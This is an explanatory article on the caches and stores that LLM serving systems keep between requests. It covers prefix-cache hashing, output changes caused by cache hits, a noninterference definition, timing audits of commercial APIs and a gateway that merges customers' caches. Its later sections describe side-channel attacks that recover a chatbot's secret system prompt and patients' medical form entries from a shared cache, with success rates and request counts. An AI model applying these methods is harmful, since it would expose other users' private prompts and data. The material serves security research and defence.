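# Prompt caches, shared KV caches and retrieval stores: the state AI services keep outside model weights

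## How AI services keep state between requests

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and freezes before customers use the model, so nothing a customer types changes them. Engineers often call such a model stateless because every request starts from the same weights and the model has only the text of that request to work with.

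Between requests, the service around a model keeps data on its servers, which may include half-processed prompts, finished answers, web pages from an earlier search and transcripts of old conversations. Most of this saves time and money. It also affects privacy, because many customers share the same machines, and it matters for AI safety proposals that need a system to begin every task with no trace of the one before. In both cases, the effect depends on what the service stores, for how long, who can access it, and whether it changes the model's later output.

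### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone at a law firm sends a hosted model a long supply contract and asks how much notice either side must give. The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come before this message. The combined input is about 5,000 tokens, each a word or part of a word.

The server first runs all 5,000 tokens through the model until it can predict the answer's first token. This phase is called prefill, and the user experiences it as a pause, known as the time to first token. In the next phase, decode, the model produces one token at a time, and the server appends each one to the text before the next step, until the answer ends. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two phases strain the hardware differently. Prefill handles the whole prompt in parallel, so arithmetic speed limits it. Each decode step produces only one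 token but has to load all the weights and a record of every earlier token, so the limit is how fast memory can deliver data.

That record of earlier tokens is the KV cache. Text passes through the model in a stack of layers, and in each layer every token has a list of numbers that represents it. From that list the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the keys $k_j$ of the tokens so far, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

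$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Both sums stop at $i$, which is what matters for caching. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, a "causal mask" blocks every later position.

In the first layer, the key and value of token $i$ are computed from that token and its position. The layer's output at $i$ combines information only from positions 1 to $i$. The second layer computes its keys and values from that output, so they too depend only on tokens 1 to $i$, and the same is true in every later layer. The contract's keys and values are therefore the same whether the question after it concerns notice periods or late payment. Once computed, they never change, and every later decode step needs them, which is why Lockwood (2026), in *What are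 KV caches really?*, calls them ideal for caching. Without the cache, the user would wait through the prefill pause again before every token of the answer.

A token's keys and values depend on the text before it. Those for the word "payment" in clause 9 carry information from clauses 1 to 8 and the system prompt, so they change if the same clause follows a different opening. A server therefore can't process the contract once and insert the result into the middle of any prompt, at least not without approximation. It can reuse only a prefix, which is an unbroken run of tokens from the beginning of the prompt.

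### How much memory this takes

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer keeps 8 sets of keys and values per token (one for each "key-value head"), each key and each value is 128 numbers long, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. With a factor of 2 because there is a key and a value:

$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

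The cache for the 5,000-token contract request takes about 655 MB, while the text takes about 20 KB. The model's weights take about 16 GB at the same precision, so 25 requests of this size occupy about as much memory as the model. One request at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens would need 17 GB. This growth with length turned previously stateless serving engines into "intensely stateful systems", in the words of Noor and colleagues.

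The arithmetic doesn't fit every current model. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four. Each of the other layers keeps a recurrent state, a single block of numbers that it updates with each token instead of adding a new key and value. To reuse a prefix, a server needs a snapshot of that state at the exact point where the shared text ends, which is far bigger than one token's keys and values (vLLM, 2026). The snapshot still depends only on the prefix, so everything below about matching and sharing also applies to these models.

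### Keeping the cache after the request ends

When the answer is complete, the server can discard the keys and values or keep them for later requests. Most serving engines discarded them when *SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced the open-source engine of the same name, came out. SGLang keeps them, and so does vLLM, another widely used open-source engine. The stored keys and values form a prefix cache, which commercial providers sell as "prompt caching". If a colleague at the law firm asks about late payment under the same contract, the server finds the long shared beginning in memory (a cache hit) and runs prefill only on the new question. On a cache miss, it has to process the whole prompt.

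In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under vLLM on one Nvidia A100 chip, with prompts that shared a 2,119-token prefix. The first token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds on a cache miss and 32.8 milliseconds on a cache hit.

To find a stored prefix quickly, vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of fixed size and computes a hash of each: a short fingerprint that two different inputs will practically never share. Every block's hash also takes in the hash of the block before it. With $H$ for the hash function,

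$$h_1=H(\text{block}_1),\qquad h_j=H(h_{j-1},\ \text{block}_j)$$

so that $h_j$ identifies the whole prompt up to the end of block $j$. This hash is the block's cache key (no relation to the keys inside attention). vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* lists further ingredients that can go into it, among them a fingerprint of any image in the prompt and a cache salt, a secret or account-specific value that stops requests without it from matching. The default block was 16 tokens for a long time; the current vLLM configuration sets it to 64.

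Two short prompts show how the matching works, with blocks of four tokens and, for simplicity, one token per word.

| Block | First prompt | Second prompt | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are a helpful | You are a helpful | yes |
| 2 | travel agent for families | travel agent for families | yes |
| 3 | Find cheap flights to | Find cheap hotels in | no |
| 4 | Lisbon in early May | Lisbon in early May | no |

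The second request reuses eight tokens. Both prompts also share "Find cheap", but vLLM caches and matches only whole blocks in this scheme, so those two tokens go through prefill again. Block 4 has the same words in both prompts but still misses, because its hash includes the hash of block 3, which differs. The miss is correct because the keys and values for "Lisbon" are different after "hotels".

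If two different prompts produced the same hash, the server would reuse someone else's keys and values, and the answer could draw on text the user never sent. Older versions of vLLM did not guarantee against such collisions. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, a cryptographic hash for which nobody has found a collision.

SGLang stores prompts in a radix tree instead of blocks. Each branch of the tree holds a sequence of tokens, and SGLang follows a new prompt from the root for as long as the tokens match. For the two travel prompts, it would match ten tokens, including "Find cheap", and then split the branch. The tree also holds the model's replies, because the next turn of a chat begins with the whole conversation so far, including the last reply.

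Both engines keep stored keys and values until the server needs the memory, with no fixed expiry time, and then delete those that have been idle longest. They discard the ends of prompts before the beginnings, so a system prompt that many users share tends to outlast any one user's question. How long a particular prompt stays stored therefore depends on other users' traffic, unless the provider sets a time limit.

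The inputs to the hash determine who can reuse a cached block. By default, as Addagada points out, the only inputs are the tokens, so nothing identifies the tenant (the customer account) whose request created the block. In a cache shared by all tenants, one tenant's request can hit a block that another's created. The second tenant gains no text from the hit, having already sent exactly those tokens, but the faster response reveals that somebody sent them before. Commercial services therefore limit sharing to one organization, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go* (2026).

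### Whether a hit can change the answer

In theory, prefix caching can't change a model's outputs, because the stored numbers are the ones the server would have computed anyway. vLLM's documentation describes it as "almost a free lunch" that leaves the outputs unchanged.

Measurements from 2026 contradict this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that switching the cache on changed the generated text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three families of models. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task in a series of steps, and found that prefix reuse changed the agent's course of action in 36.2 to 91.2% of episodes, depending on the configuration.

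The cause is rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digit of the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. After a cache hit, the server processes fewer tokens at once and may add its numbers in a different order. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the text that follows may then differ too.

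These percentages compare a cache that is on with one that is off, not two users' histories on one server. But with the cache on, whether a request hits or misses depends on earlier traffic, which can therefore in principle slightly change the wording of a later answer. A further test in *Same Request, Different Answer* comes closer to comparing histories. Repeating a run with the cache off changed nothing. Repeating it with the cache on changed a great deal under default settings, but little once the experimenters disabled the server-level prompt cache, which suggests that state left over from the first run affected the second. None of this puts one customer's words into another's answer, but it does mean that the cache can affect the output on real machines.

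### Other stores around the model

A prefix cache shortens prefill, but the model still generates every answer from scratch. Other stores replace part of that work or add to the prompt, so they affect the answer much more directly.

A semantic cache stores finished answers. It represents each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. When a new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's, the service returns the old answer without running the model. A simpler kind of cache does this only when the two prompts are identical.

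A tool-result cache stores the results of a model's searches, page fetches and program runs, so that a later call gets the saved copy. If a page has changed since it was saved, or if someone has planted a false copy, the model uses the wrong text.

A retrieval store is a database of documents, notes or past conversations whose purpose is to influence later answers. The service searches it, often by embedding, and inserts what it finds into the next prompt.

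### A definition of "stateless"

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave computer security an exact definition of noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with a second if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expressed this as a comparison between two runs of a machine. One run follows any sequence of actions, and the other follows the same sequence with everything the first group did deleted, or "purged". After each run, a member of the second group performs the same further action. If the output of that action can ever differ between the two runs, the first group has interfered.

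Both works deal with machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. A language model usually picks its next token partly at random, so two runs may differ although nobody interfered, and the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let $x$ be what a user sends, $h$ the history of all earlier requests to the service, and $o$ what the user observes. The service satisfies noninterference if, for every query $x$ and any two histories $h$ and $h'$,

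$$P(o\mid x,h)=P(o\mid x,h')$$

The natural unit for this is an episode, meaning one bounded task or conversation after which the system is supposed to reset. Within an episode, $x$ includes the conversation so far, so a chatbot can use the user's first question at the fifth turn without violating the condition. The history $h$ covers all earlier episodes, including those with the same user. This makes the condition stricter than the one from 1982, which concerns only what other parties did. For example, an assistant that brings up last week's chat with the same user is not stateless, even though it may leak nothing to anyone.

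If $o$ is only the content of the answer, a service that passes is stateless in content. If $o$ also includes the times at which the tokens arrive, a service that passes is stateless in content and timing. The second condition implies the first, but a service with a prefix cache can meet the first without meeting the second. Apart from rounding differences, the probability of each possible answer is the same after any history, but the waiting time can change. In Addagada's experiment, the wait was about 33 milliseconds if an earlier request had left the prefix in memory and about 150 milliseconds if none had.

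As it stands the definition gives only a yes or a no, and it fails a service for a rounding error just as it does for a stranger's contract in the middle of an answer. The size of a failure needs its own measure. A standard one is the total variation distance between the two distributions,

$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_o\bigl|P(o\mid x,h)-P(o\mid x,h')\bigr|$$

(with an integral in place of the sum for continuous times). Someone who sees a single response and has to guess which of two equally likely histories preceded it can be right at most $(1+\delta)/2$ of the time. This limit rises from one half, no better than chance, at $\delta=0$ to 1 at $\delta=1$. Repeated queries can make a correct guess nearly certain even when $\delta$ is small but nonzero, provided that the queries don't change what they measure, as a probe does when it fills the cache.

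The standard is much harder to meet when it includes timing. On a shared machine, other people's requests cause queues, and *Where the Savings Go* cites older research showing that common scheduling methods reveal one user's load to another. Hardly any shared service could fully pass the timing test, so a failure calls for a closer look at what the delay reveals. Revealing that somebody recently sent this exact paragraph may do harm, while revealing that the machine was busy a moment ago is harmless to most people. Each case below gets both tests, content alone and content with timing.

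## Timing audits of commercial APIs

Addagada timed cache hits on one machine under the experimenter's control. But a customer of a commercial service sends requests over the internet through an API, the interface that a provider offers to other people's software, so the delay they measure also includes network traffic, queues and other work on the provider's machines. That noise might hide the effect of a cache hit. If it doesn't, the delay is a side channel, an observable by-product of a computation that reveals something about data the observer can't see.

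In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford University tested 17 providers to find out which kept a prefix cache and whether one customer's request could hit a cache entry left by another customer's. Their results, published in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), describe the services as they were then, and several providers have changed their systems since.

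### How the Stanford audit worked

The audit needed waiting times both for requests that would hit a cache, if the provider had one, and for requests that could not. Gu and colleagues used two accounts that they controlled, a "victim" and an "attacker".

For each timing in the hit condition, the victim sent a 5,000-token prompt of random letters separated by spaces. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens (95%) and a different ending, and recorded the response time. For each timing in the miss condition, the attacker sent a random prompt that shared nothing with any earlier one. Each condition had 250 timings.

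Random letters make an accidental match with another customer's prompt practically impossible. They also let the researchers generate a new prompt for each measurement. Since probes are cached like any other request, a second probe with the same text would hit the first one's cache entry.

To compare the two sets, the audit used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of responses in the hit condition that arrived within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share in the miss condition. The test looks for the time at which the hit condition is furthest ahead:

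$$D=\max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr]$$

Suppose there were only five timings in each condition, in milliseconds:

| Condition | Timings |
|---|---|
| Hit | 210, 220, 240, 260, 400 |
| Miss | 310, 330, 350, 390, 420 |

By 300 milliseconds, four of the five hit responses and none of the misses have arrived, so the gap between the two fractions is 0.8, the largest at any cut-off. The slow response at 400 milliseconds, perhaps caused by a network delay, has little effect on this gap but would have raised an average considerably.

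The next step is to calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the provider has no cache, the labels "hit" and "miss" are arbitrary, so all 252 ways of splitting the ten times into two groups of five are equally likely. Ten of them give the hit group a gap of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 10/252, or about 4%.

Gu and colleagues required a p-value below $10^{-8}$. With 250 timings per condition, that takes a gap $D$ of at least 68 responses out of 250, or 27 percentage points. This strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but it misses weak leaks. $D$ is also a lower limit on the total variation distance $\delta$ between the two conditions, because $\delta$ allows any rule for telling them apart, while $D$ allows only a cut-off in time. At $D=0.27$, someone who sees a single response and applies the best cut-off can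 tell a hit from a miss roughly 64% of the time. A cache that leaks less than that per response would probably have passed the audit.

The researchers tested four levels of cache sharing. In the first, one account repeated an identical prompt. In the second, the same account changed the prompt's ending. In the third, the attacker used a different account in the victim's organization, and in the fourth, the attacker used an account with no connection to the victim's. A detection at the fourth level means that unrelated users share a cache.

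### What it found in 2024

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared a cache across all users. At OpenAI, they detected this sharing in the embedding model.

Each detection uses 500 timings, but an attacker investigating a particular prompt may get only one. The audit therefore also computed average precision to measure how informative single timings were. This method ranks all responses from fastest to slowest and labels the fastest ones hits. Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, and average precision is its average as the list grows to include every true hit. With equal numbers of hits and misses, random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Most of the shared caches scored near 0.8, so a single timing allows a useful guess about one prompt, though many such guesses would be wrong.

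The tests were cheap. A provider may spread its traffic over many machines, each with its own cache, so in the largest tests the victim sent every prompt 25 times to make it likelier that the attacker's request would land on a machine that had seen it. With the attacker's two requests, that makes 27 requests for each pair of timings:

$$250\times 27\times 5{,}000 = 33.75\text{ million tokens}$$

At the prices of the small models in the audit, this came to between 1.69 and 8.44 dollars, which any customer could afford.

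Knowing that somebody recently sent the same opening can be useful to an attacker who already has most of the text, but it is of no use when the opening is random letters. An attacker with a clinic's standard intake form, for example, could check whether anyone has recently submitted it with a certain patient's name filled in. The attacker can extend the method to text they don't have by guessing one token at a time.

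The eight detections are a minimum. The Chinese company DeepSeek returned a count of cached tokens with each response, which showed that its cache was working, but its timings did not pass the test. The audit therefore can't distinguish a provider with no cache from one whose cache had too small or too erratic an effect on the delay to pass the test at $10^{-8}$.

Timing also gave evidence about the design of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had not published. Many embedding models are encoders, in which each token's numbers depend on the tokens both before and after it. Changing the end of a text therefore alters the stored numbers at the beginning, and the server can't reuse them. OpenAI's model produced cache hits when only the last 5% of the text changed. Using only a customer account and measured response times, Gu and colleagues inferred that the model is a decoder-only transformer,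 with the same causal mask as a chat model. They present this as evidence, not proof, but the inference follows from how prefix caches work.

At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their findings. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), a later study of the same kind, reports that most providers introduced their limits on sharing after the audit.

### Traces in the output

A cache hit can slightly change an embedding as well as speed up the response. Gu and colleagues found that embeddings OpenAI computed with and without a cached prefix differed by $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ per coordinate. OpenAI's small embedding model returns 1,536 coordinates with a typical size of about 0.026, so the difference is well under one percent of a typical coordinate and would hardly ever reorder search results. But if uncached embeddings are stable from one run to the next, an attacker could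 detect a hit without timing anything, by comparing an embedding with another of the same text made after the cache had emptied.

*Same Request, Different Answer* tested models that write text with the cache on and off, and also varied what the server had done beforehand. The second test comes very close to the definition of noninterference. It used 80 tasks in which a model operates simulated software by calling its functions. The tasks ran in ten random orders, each on a freshly started server, so every task had ten different histories. The model always chose its most probable token and handled one request at a time, which ruled out chance and interference from simultaneous requests.

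With the cache off, the model produced exactly the same tokens whatever the order of the tasks. With it on, between 12 and 20 of the 80 tasks, depending on the numerical format of the weights, produced output that differed from the uncached run after some sequences of earlier tasks but not others. Only a stored prefix carried over from one task to the next, yet the content of the output depended on earlier tasks. This happened on ordinary software, without a bug or an attacker.

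In the same experiment, overwriting the cache with one fixed prompt before every task removed the influence of earlier tasks, because each task then began from the same state. The outputs were identical across three different task orders in all 205,472 tokens compared. They still differed from the uncached outputs on 40 to 80% of tasks.

How often cached and uncached runs differ depends heavily on how the server stores the weights. To save memory, many people run models in quantized form, with each weight rounded to fewer bits. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B under llama.cpp, a popular open-source engine, the share of tasks that changed rose from 37.4% with 16-bit weights to 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Cache hits caused larger numerical disturbances in the 4-bit model, while near-ties between tokens were hardly more common. When the experimenters ran the same 4-bit weights through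 the engine's 16-bit arithmetic, the share fell to 33.4%, which indicates that the increase came mostly from the way llama.cpp calculates with quantized weights and little from the rounded weights themselves.

Cache hits did not make the model measurably worse. When the model ran with 4-bit weights on 500 grade-school mathematics problems, a cache hit changed the text of 45.4% of the answers but changed whether the answer was correct in only 12 cases. The model solved 453 problems without the cache and 459 with it, a difference that chance easily explains.

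*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reports that with 16-bit arithmetic, cached and uncached generation produced different text in every case, across three models. This is a much larger effect than in *Same Request, Different Answer*, where 3.5% of answers to mathematics problems changed with 16-bit weights, but the two papers tested different things. Chodavarapu and Xu's uncached runs had no KV cache even within a single answer and recomputed the whole text before every new token, which no commercial service does. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, both runs used a KV cache while writing and differed only in where the beginning of the prompt came from. Chodavarapu and Xu do provide good evidence about the cause, because when they switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the numerical differences shrank by eight orders of magnitude and no token changed.

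Engineers can also remove the differences by making the server add its numbers in the same order on a hit and on a miss. *Vosti* (2026) specifies an inference engine in which every stored key and value must equal a fixed function of the weights, the tokens so far and the position:

$$\text{kv}[p]=f_{\text{KV}}(W,\ \text{tokens},\ p)$$

The function doesn't depend on which request computed an entry or when, so a reused entry equals a freshly computed one. The proof then extends this to the logits, the scores the model uses to pick its next token. SGLang has a deterministic mode with a similar aim. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, it is optional, slows the server down, and gives matching results on two of the engine's three attention implementations. Turning the prefix cache off also works, but loses all of the cache's benefit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured that benefit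 at anywhere from no gain in throughput to more than fivefold, depending on how much the prompts overlap.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* promises a response "identical to what you would get if prompt caching were not used". OpenAI writes that caching doesn't change how the model generates tokens, but that identical requests may still produce different outputs. The experiments covered open engines running models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't refute Anthropic's claim, but they do show that it can't be taken for granted. It holds to the last digit only if the company's servers have something like *Vosti*'s guarantee. Otherwise it describes the mathematical calculation rather than what the servers actually compute.

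### When a gateway merges its customers

Restricting a cache to one organization protects customers from one another only if each organization is a single customer. OpenRouter is a gateway that lets people use models from many providers through one account and interface. It forwards customers' prompts to the providers using its own credentials, so each provider receives heavy traffic that appears to come from a single organization.

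Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, Fahey tested whether this merges the customers' caches, using one model each from OpenAI and two hosts of open-weight models, Groq and Fireworks. The method followed the Stanford audit. Each prompt was 4,096 random letters long, and the attacker's probe shared its first 3,891 letters with the victim's prompt. Each round included a cache miss, the victim's prompt and the attacker's probe, sent in close succession so that a network slowdown would affect hits and misses alike. Fahey ran 250 rounds for each combination of provider and route.

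Fahey had another signal besides the delay. Some providers return a count of the prompt tokens that came from the cache, because they charge less for them. Network noise doesn't affect this count.

The prompts went directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with its shared credentials, or through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key (OpenRouter calls this "bring your own key"). These are the results when the victim and attacker had separate accounts. The p-values come from the timing test, and the percentages come from the token counts.

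| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter's credentials | Customer's own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | no hits; p = 0.0083 | 100% hits; p = 0.0017 | no hits; p = 0.69 |
| Fireworks | p = 0.61 | p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | p = 0.61 |
| OpenAI | no hits; p = 0.69 | 4.8% hits; p = 0.61 | no hits; p = 0.16 |

At all three providers, unrelated users did not share a cache when they accessed the API directly. They did share one when their prompts went through OpenRouter under its credentials, but not when the prompts went through OpenRouter under the customers' own keys (last column). Since OpenRouter forwarded the prompts in both cases, the shared credentials must be the cause, not the forwarding.

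The evidence varies in strength. At Groq, every response that included a count showed a hit on the stranger's prompt, while the timings alone would have detected nothing at the $10^{-8}$ threshold. If the customer can observe the count, $\delta$ is close to its maximum of 1, and one response is enough to tell a hit from a miss. At Fireworks, the evidence comes from timing. With 250 responses in each condition, a p-value of 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points, so an attacker could guess correctly about 68% of the time from a single delay.

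OpenAI's 4.8% is about 12 responses out of 250, far below Fahey's 50% standard for detection by token count. The hits still can't be accidental, because nobody else would have sent the same 3,891 random letters. OpenAI keeps each stored prefix on one machine, and a request that reaches another machine misses the cache, which may explain the low rate. But when victim and attacker used the same OpenRouter account, more than half of the probes hit, so the routing probably also depended on the customer.

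The results table in *CacheProbe* differs from the surrounding text in a few places. The text gives 0.13 as the lowest p-value for strangers with direct access, but the table lists 0.0083 for Groq. That value is slightly odd for a properly isolated cache, but it is far above the significance threshold, and the token counts showed no cache hits. The text also describes Fireworks as returning no token counts, but the table records some in one of the six Fireworks tests. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding.

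Average response times are an unreliable sign of caching, as Groq's timings show. When one account probed its own prompts directly, cache hits averaged 0.77 seconds and misses 0.46. The test still detected a difference between the two sets, and the counts confirmed that the cache was working. A few very slow hits could explain the higher average, as could cached data that takes longer to fetch than to recompute.

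Fahey wrote to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply to the invitation that followed. The study tested one model from each of three providers over a few weeks, so it doesn't show how the gateway treats its other models, or how it works a year later. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* now describes "sticky" routing, which keeps sending a customer's requests to the same provider so that more of them hit the cache. It says customers can control this by giving related requests a common session label. The company also offers a cache of finished answers, which does separate customers, since each API key has its own cache according to OpenRouter's *Response caching*.

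The providers isolated organizations and OpenRouter forwarded prompts, as each had promised, so no one had obviously made a mistake. The same gap in isolation can occur wherever a company sends many people's prompts through one account, as most apps built on someone else's model do.

### What the providers' rules now say

The large providers publish their caching rules, which had become quite detailed by November 2026. OpenAI shares cached prefixes within an organization but never between organizations or across regional processing boundaries. Anthropic shares them only within a workspace, a subdivision of an organization, for customers who use its own API; on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's cloud, they can be shared throughout an organization but not outside it. Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, which covers the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, rules out sharing between Azure subscriptions.

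Lifetimes run from about five minutes to 24 hours. In the table, the price of an ordinary input token is 1.

| Service | Lifetime of a cached prefix | Price to store | Price to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours; at most 24 hours | 1.25, or 2.5 for 12 hours | 0.1 (0.05 on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra) |
| OpenAI, earlier models | 5 to 10 idle minutes, up to an hour; or up to 24 hours | no separate rate given | varies by model |
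| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed at each use | 1.25, or 2 for 1 hour | 0.1 on most models, down to 0.025 |
| Microsoft Azure, standard option | 5 to 10 idle minutes, at most an hour after last use | varies by model | varies by model |

Reading the law firm's 5,000-token contract with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents without caching, 5 cents if the contract is also stored for five minutes, and a tenth of a cent each time the stored copy is reused. If the firm asks ten questions in quick succession, caching cuts the total cost of reading the contract from 40 cents to about 6. Few customers will give up savings this large to get a cleaner reset.

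Providers have moved towards keeping prompts for longer. When OpenAI announced prompt caching in 2024, it removed every cached prompt within an hour of its last use. The limit is now 24 hours. For earlier models that offer both limits, most organizations get the longer one by default, while customers with a no-retention contract get the shorter one. Anthropic restarts the expiry timer each time a request uses an entry, so a system prompt in constant use can stay in the cache indefinitely. Neither company lets customers clear the cache manually. To avoid reusing an entry, they have to wait for it to expire or change the beginning of the prompt so that it no longer matches.

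The companies keep the keys and values, not the text. OpenAI may hold them encrypted on storage attached to the GPUs. Anthropic holds them in memory with hashes of the prompts and deletes them soon after they expire.

The discount creates another side channel. A cache hit on Claude Fable 5.2 costs one fortieth of the ordinary price, and the response includes the exact number of tokens that came from the cache, so anyone who shares the cache can detect a hit without timing the response. For OpenAI's newer models, this count has become a less reliable sign that the server reused stored numbers. OpenAI explains that the minimum lifetime entitles the customer to the lower price but doesn't guarantee such reuse or a faster response. Fahey reasonably treated the count as proof of physical reuse in 2025, but an auditor who does so now could be measuring only how the tokens were billed.

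All these boundaries separate paying accounts. If a company offers a chatbot to a million people through one OpenAI account, those people count as one organization and can share cached prefixes. OpenAI lets the company attach a label, `prompt_cache_key`, to each customer's requests. In 2025 Fahey judged that the label was a routing hint that made shared hits less likely but still possible. OpenAI now says the label separates cache reuse between groups of requests, and recommends it as a defense against "cache-hit probing", the attack that the Stanford audit simulated. Like vLLM's cache salt, which does a similar job, the label is optional, so users depend on the chatbot company to set it.

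## Recovering another user's prompt from a shared cache

The timing audits looked for text that the testers had written themselves. They tested membership, meaning whether somebody had recently sent a prompt with a given beginning. Extraction, which means finding out what an unknown prompt says, is much harder. Since 2024, several research teams have managed it, mostly on their own servers, by running many membership tests.

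An attacker can do harm just by learning that a particular text is in the cache. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that the value of this information depends on which text the attacker already holds. If a supposed leak of a company's system prompt produces a cache hit, the leak is probably genuine, and if a confidential report produces one, somebody is having an AI read it. The attacker can't tell which of the customers sharing the cache sent the text, and has to test for it before the server deletes the entry.

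### From yes-or-no answers to text

Because a prefix cache stops matching at the first difference, an attacker can guess a prompt piece by piece. Suppose a clinic's chatbot puts each patient's details into a fixed form, with 100 possible ages, two sexes and 1,000 diagnoses. The form can be completed in 100 × 2 × 1,000 = 200,000 ways. But a guess with the right age matches more of the stored prompt than one with the wrong age, even if everything after it is wrong. The attacker can therefore find the age first, then the sex, then the diagnosis, in at most 100 + 2 + 1,000 = 1,102 guesses.

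The same approach works on free text, one token at a time. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an unknown text of $n$ tokens, it reduces the search from $V^n$ possible texts to at most $nV$ guesses. For a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is at most two million guesses instead of $10^{100}$. An attacker who uses their own language model to try the likeliest continuations first usually needs far fewer.

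Errors compound, though. Each guess builds on the ones before it, so after one wrong token nothing that follows can match. If the attacker gets each token right with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance of getting 100 tokens right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If errors are independent, an attacker who recovers each token with 95% accuracy has a 0.6% chance of recovering 100 tokens without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 90%. An attacker who notices that no continuation matches can go back and try again, but this takes more requests. False alarms also accumulate. A test that mistakes a miss for a hit 0.3% of the time has about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 100 wrong guesses.

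Repeating each test would reduce these errors, but a second test may hit the entry left by the first, as in the audits. In vLLM, an attacker also can't detect a single correct token, because the cache matches only whole blocks. SGLang is an easier target because it matches token by token.

### Stealing a chatbot's instructions

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a chatbot's secret system prompt. They ran the chatbot on their own SGLang server with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker was an ordinary user on the same local network and could talk to the chatbot or send prompts directly to the server.

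A system prompt is a convenient target because the chatbot puts it before every user's message. The attacker can push everything out of the cache with irrelevant requests, send the chatbot a message to bring the system prompt back, and test another guess. This doesn't work on another person's one-off question, because clearing the cache deletes the question too.

Song and colleagues estimate that this model takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process one token and almost no time to load it from the cache. To detect such a small difference, they compared the response time for each guess with the time for the same text ending in a very unlikely token, so that a slowdown affecting both would cancel out. Their classifier applied a threshold to the difference between the two times. With one measurement, it correctly identified 88% of hits and misclassified 10% of misses as hits. With ten measurements,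 those rates were 99% and 0.3%.

The guesses came from a language model that the team had fine-tuned on a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts. The team took the 200 target prompts from the same collection and held them out of training, so the model had been trained on text similar to the targets.

The attack recovered individual tokens with a success rate of 89.0%, averaging 5.57 guesses and 111.46 requests per recovered token. Each guess required ten measurements of the candidate and ten of the comparison text. The success rate applies to tokens, not whole prompts. The attack gave up on a position after 80 guesses, and even in the more successful half of the prompts it recovered an average of only 11.58 tokens. The best run recovered the first 81 tokens of a travel assistant's instructions, using 10,260 requests. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to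 the model that proposed the guesses, not to the timing.

### Filling in a known form

A prompt is easier to guess when the attacker knows its template. In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked a medical consultation service they had set up on a local vLLM server. Patients filled in six fields, including age, sex, disease history and symptoms, and the service inserted the answers into a fixed prompt. The attacker knew the prompt's wording and the order of the fields. The attacker also knew which answers tend to occur together, based on some 16,000 records the team had extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors.

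vLLM used 16-token blocks in this experiment. The fields started at least a block apart, so the attacker could test one complete field at a time, and the delay showed roughly how many blocks had matched. With enough calibration, the timing part of the attack recognized a correct field in about 97% of tests on 800-token prompts. Guessing the contents was the harder part.

The researchers limited each attack to five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a fixed amount of cache space, similar to the limits of a commercial service. Under these limits, their best method for diseases recovered the exact disease history in 62% of cases, with an average of 2,247 attempts per input. A different method was best at recovering complete inputs, and succeeded in 12.5% of cases with an average of 1,086 attempts. The paper's summary reports the two rates together, although they come from different methods.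 Attempts are counted per input because the attack guesses whole fields rather than individual tokens. Without the limits, the recovery rate for complete inputs rose to 49%, with an average of about 500,000 attempts.

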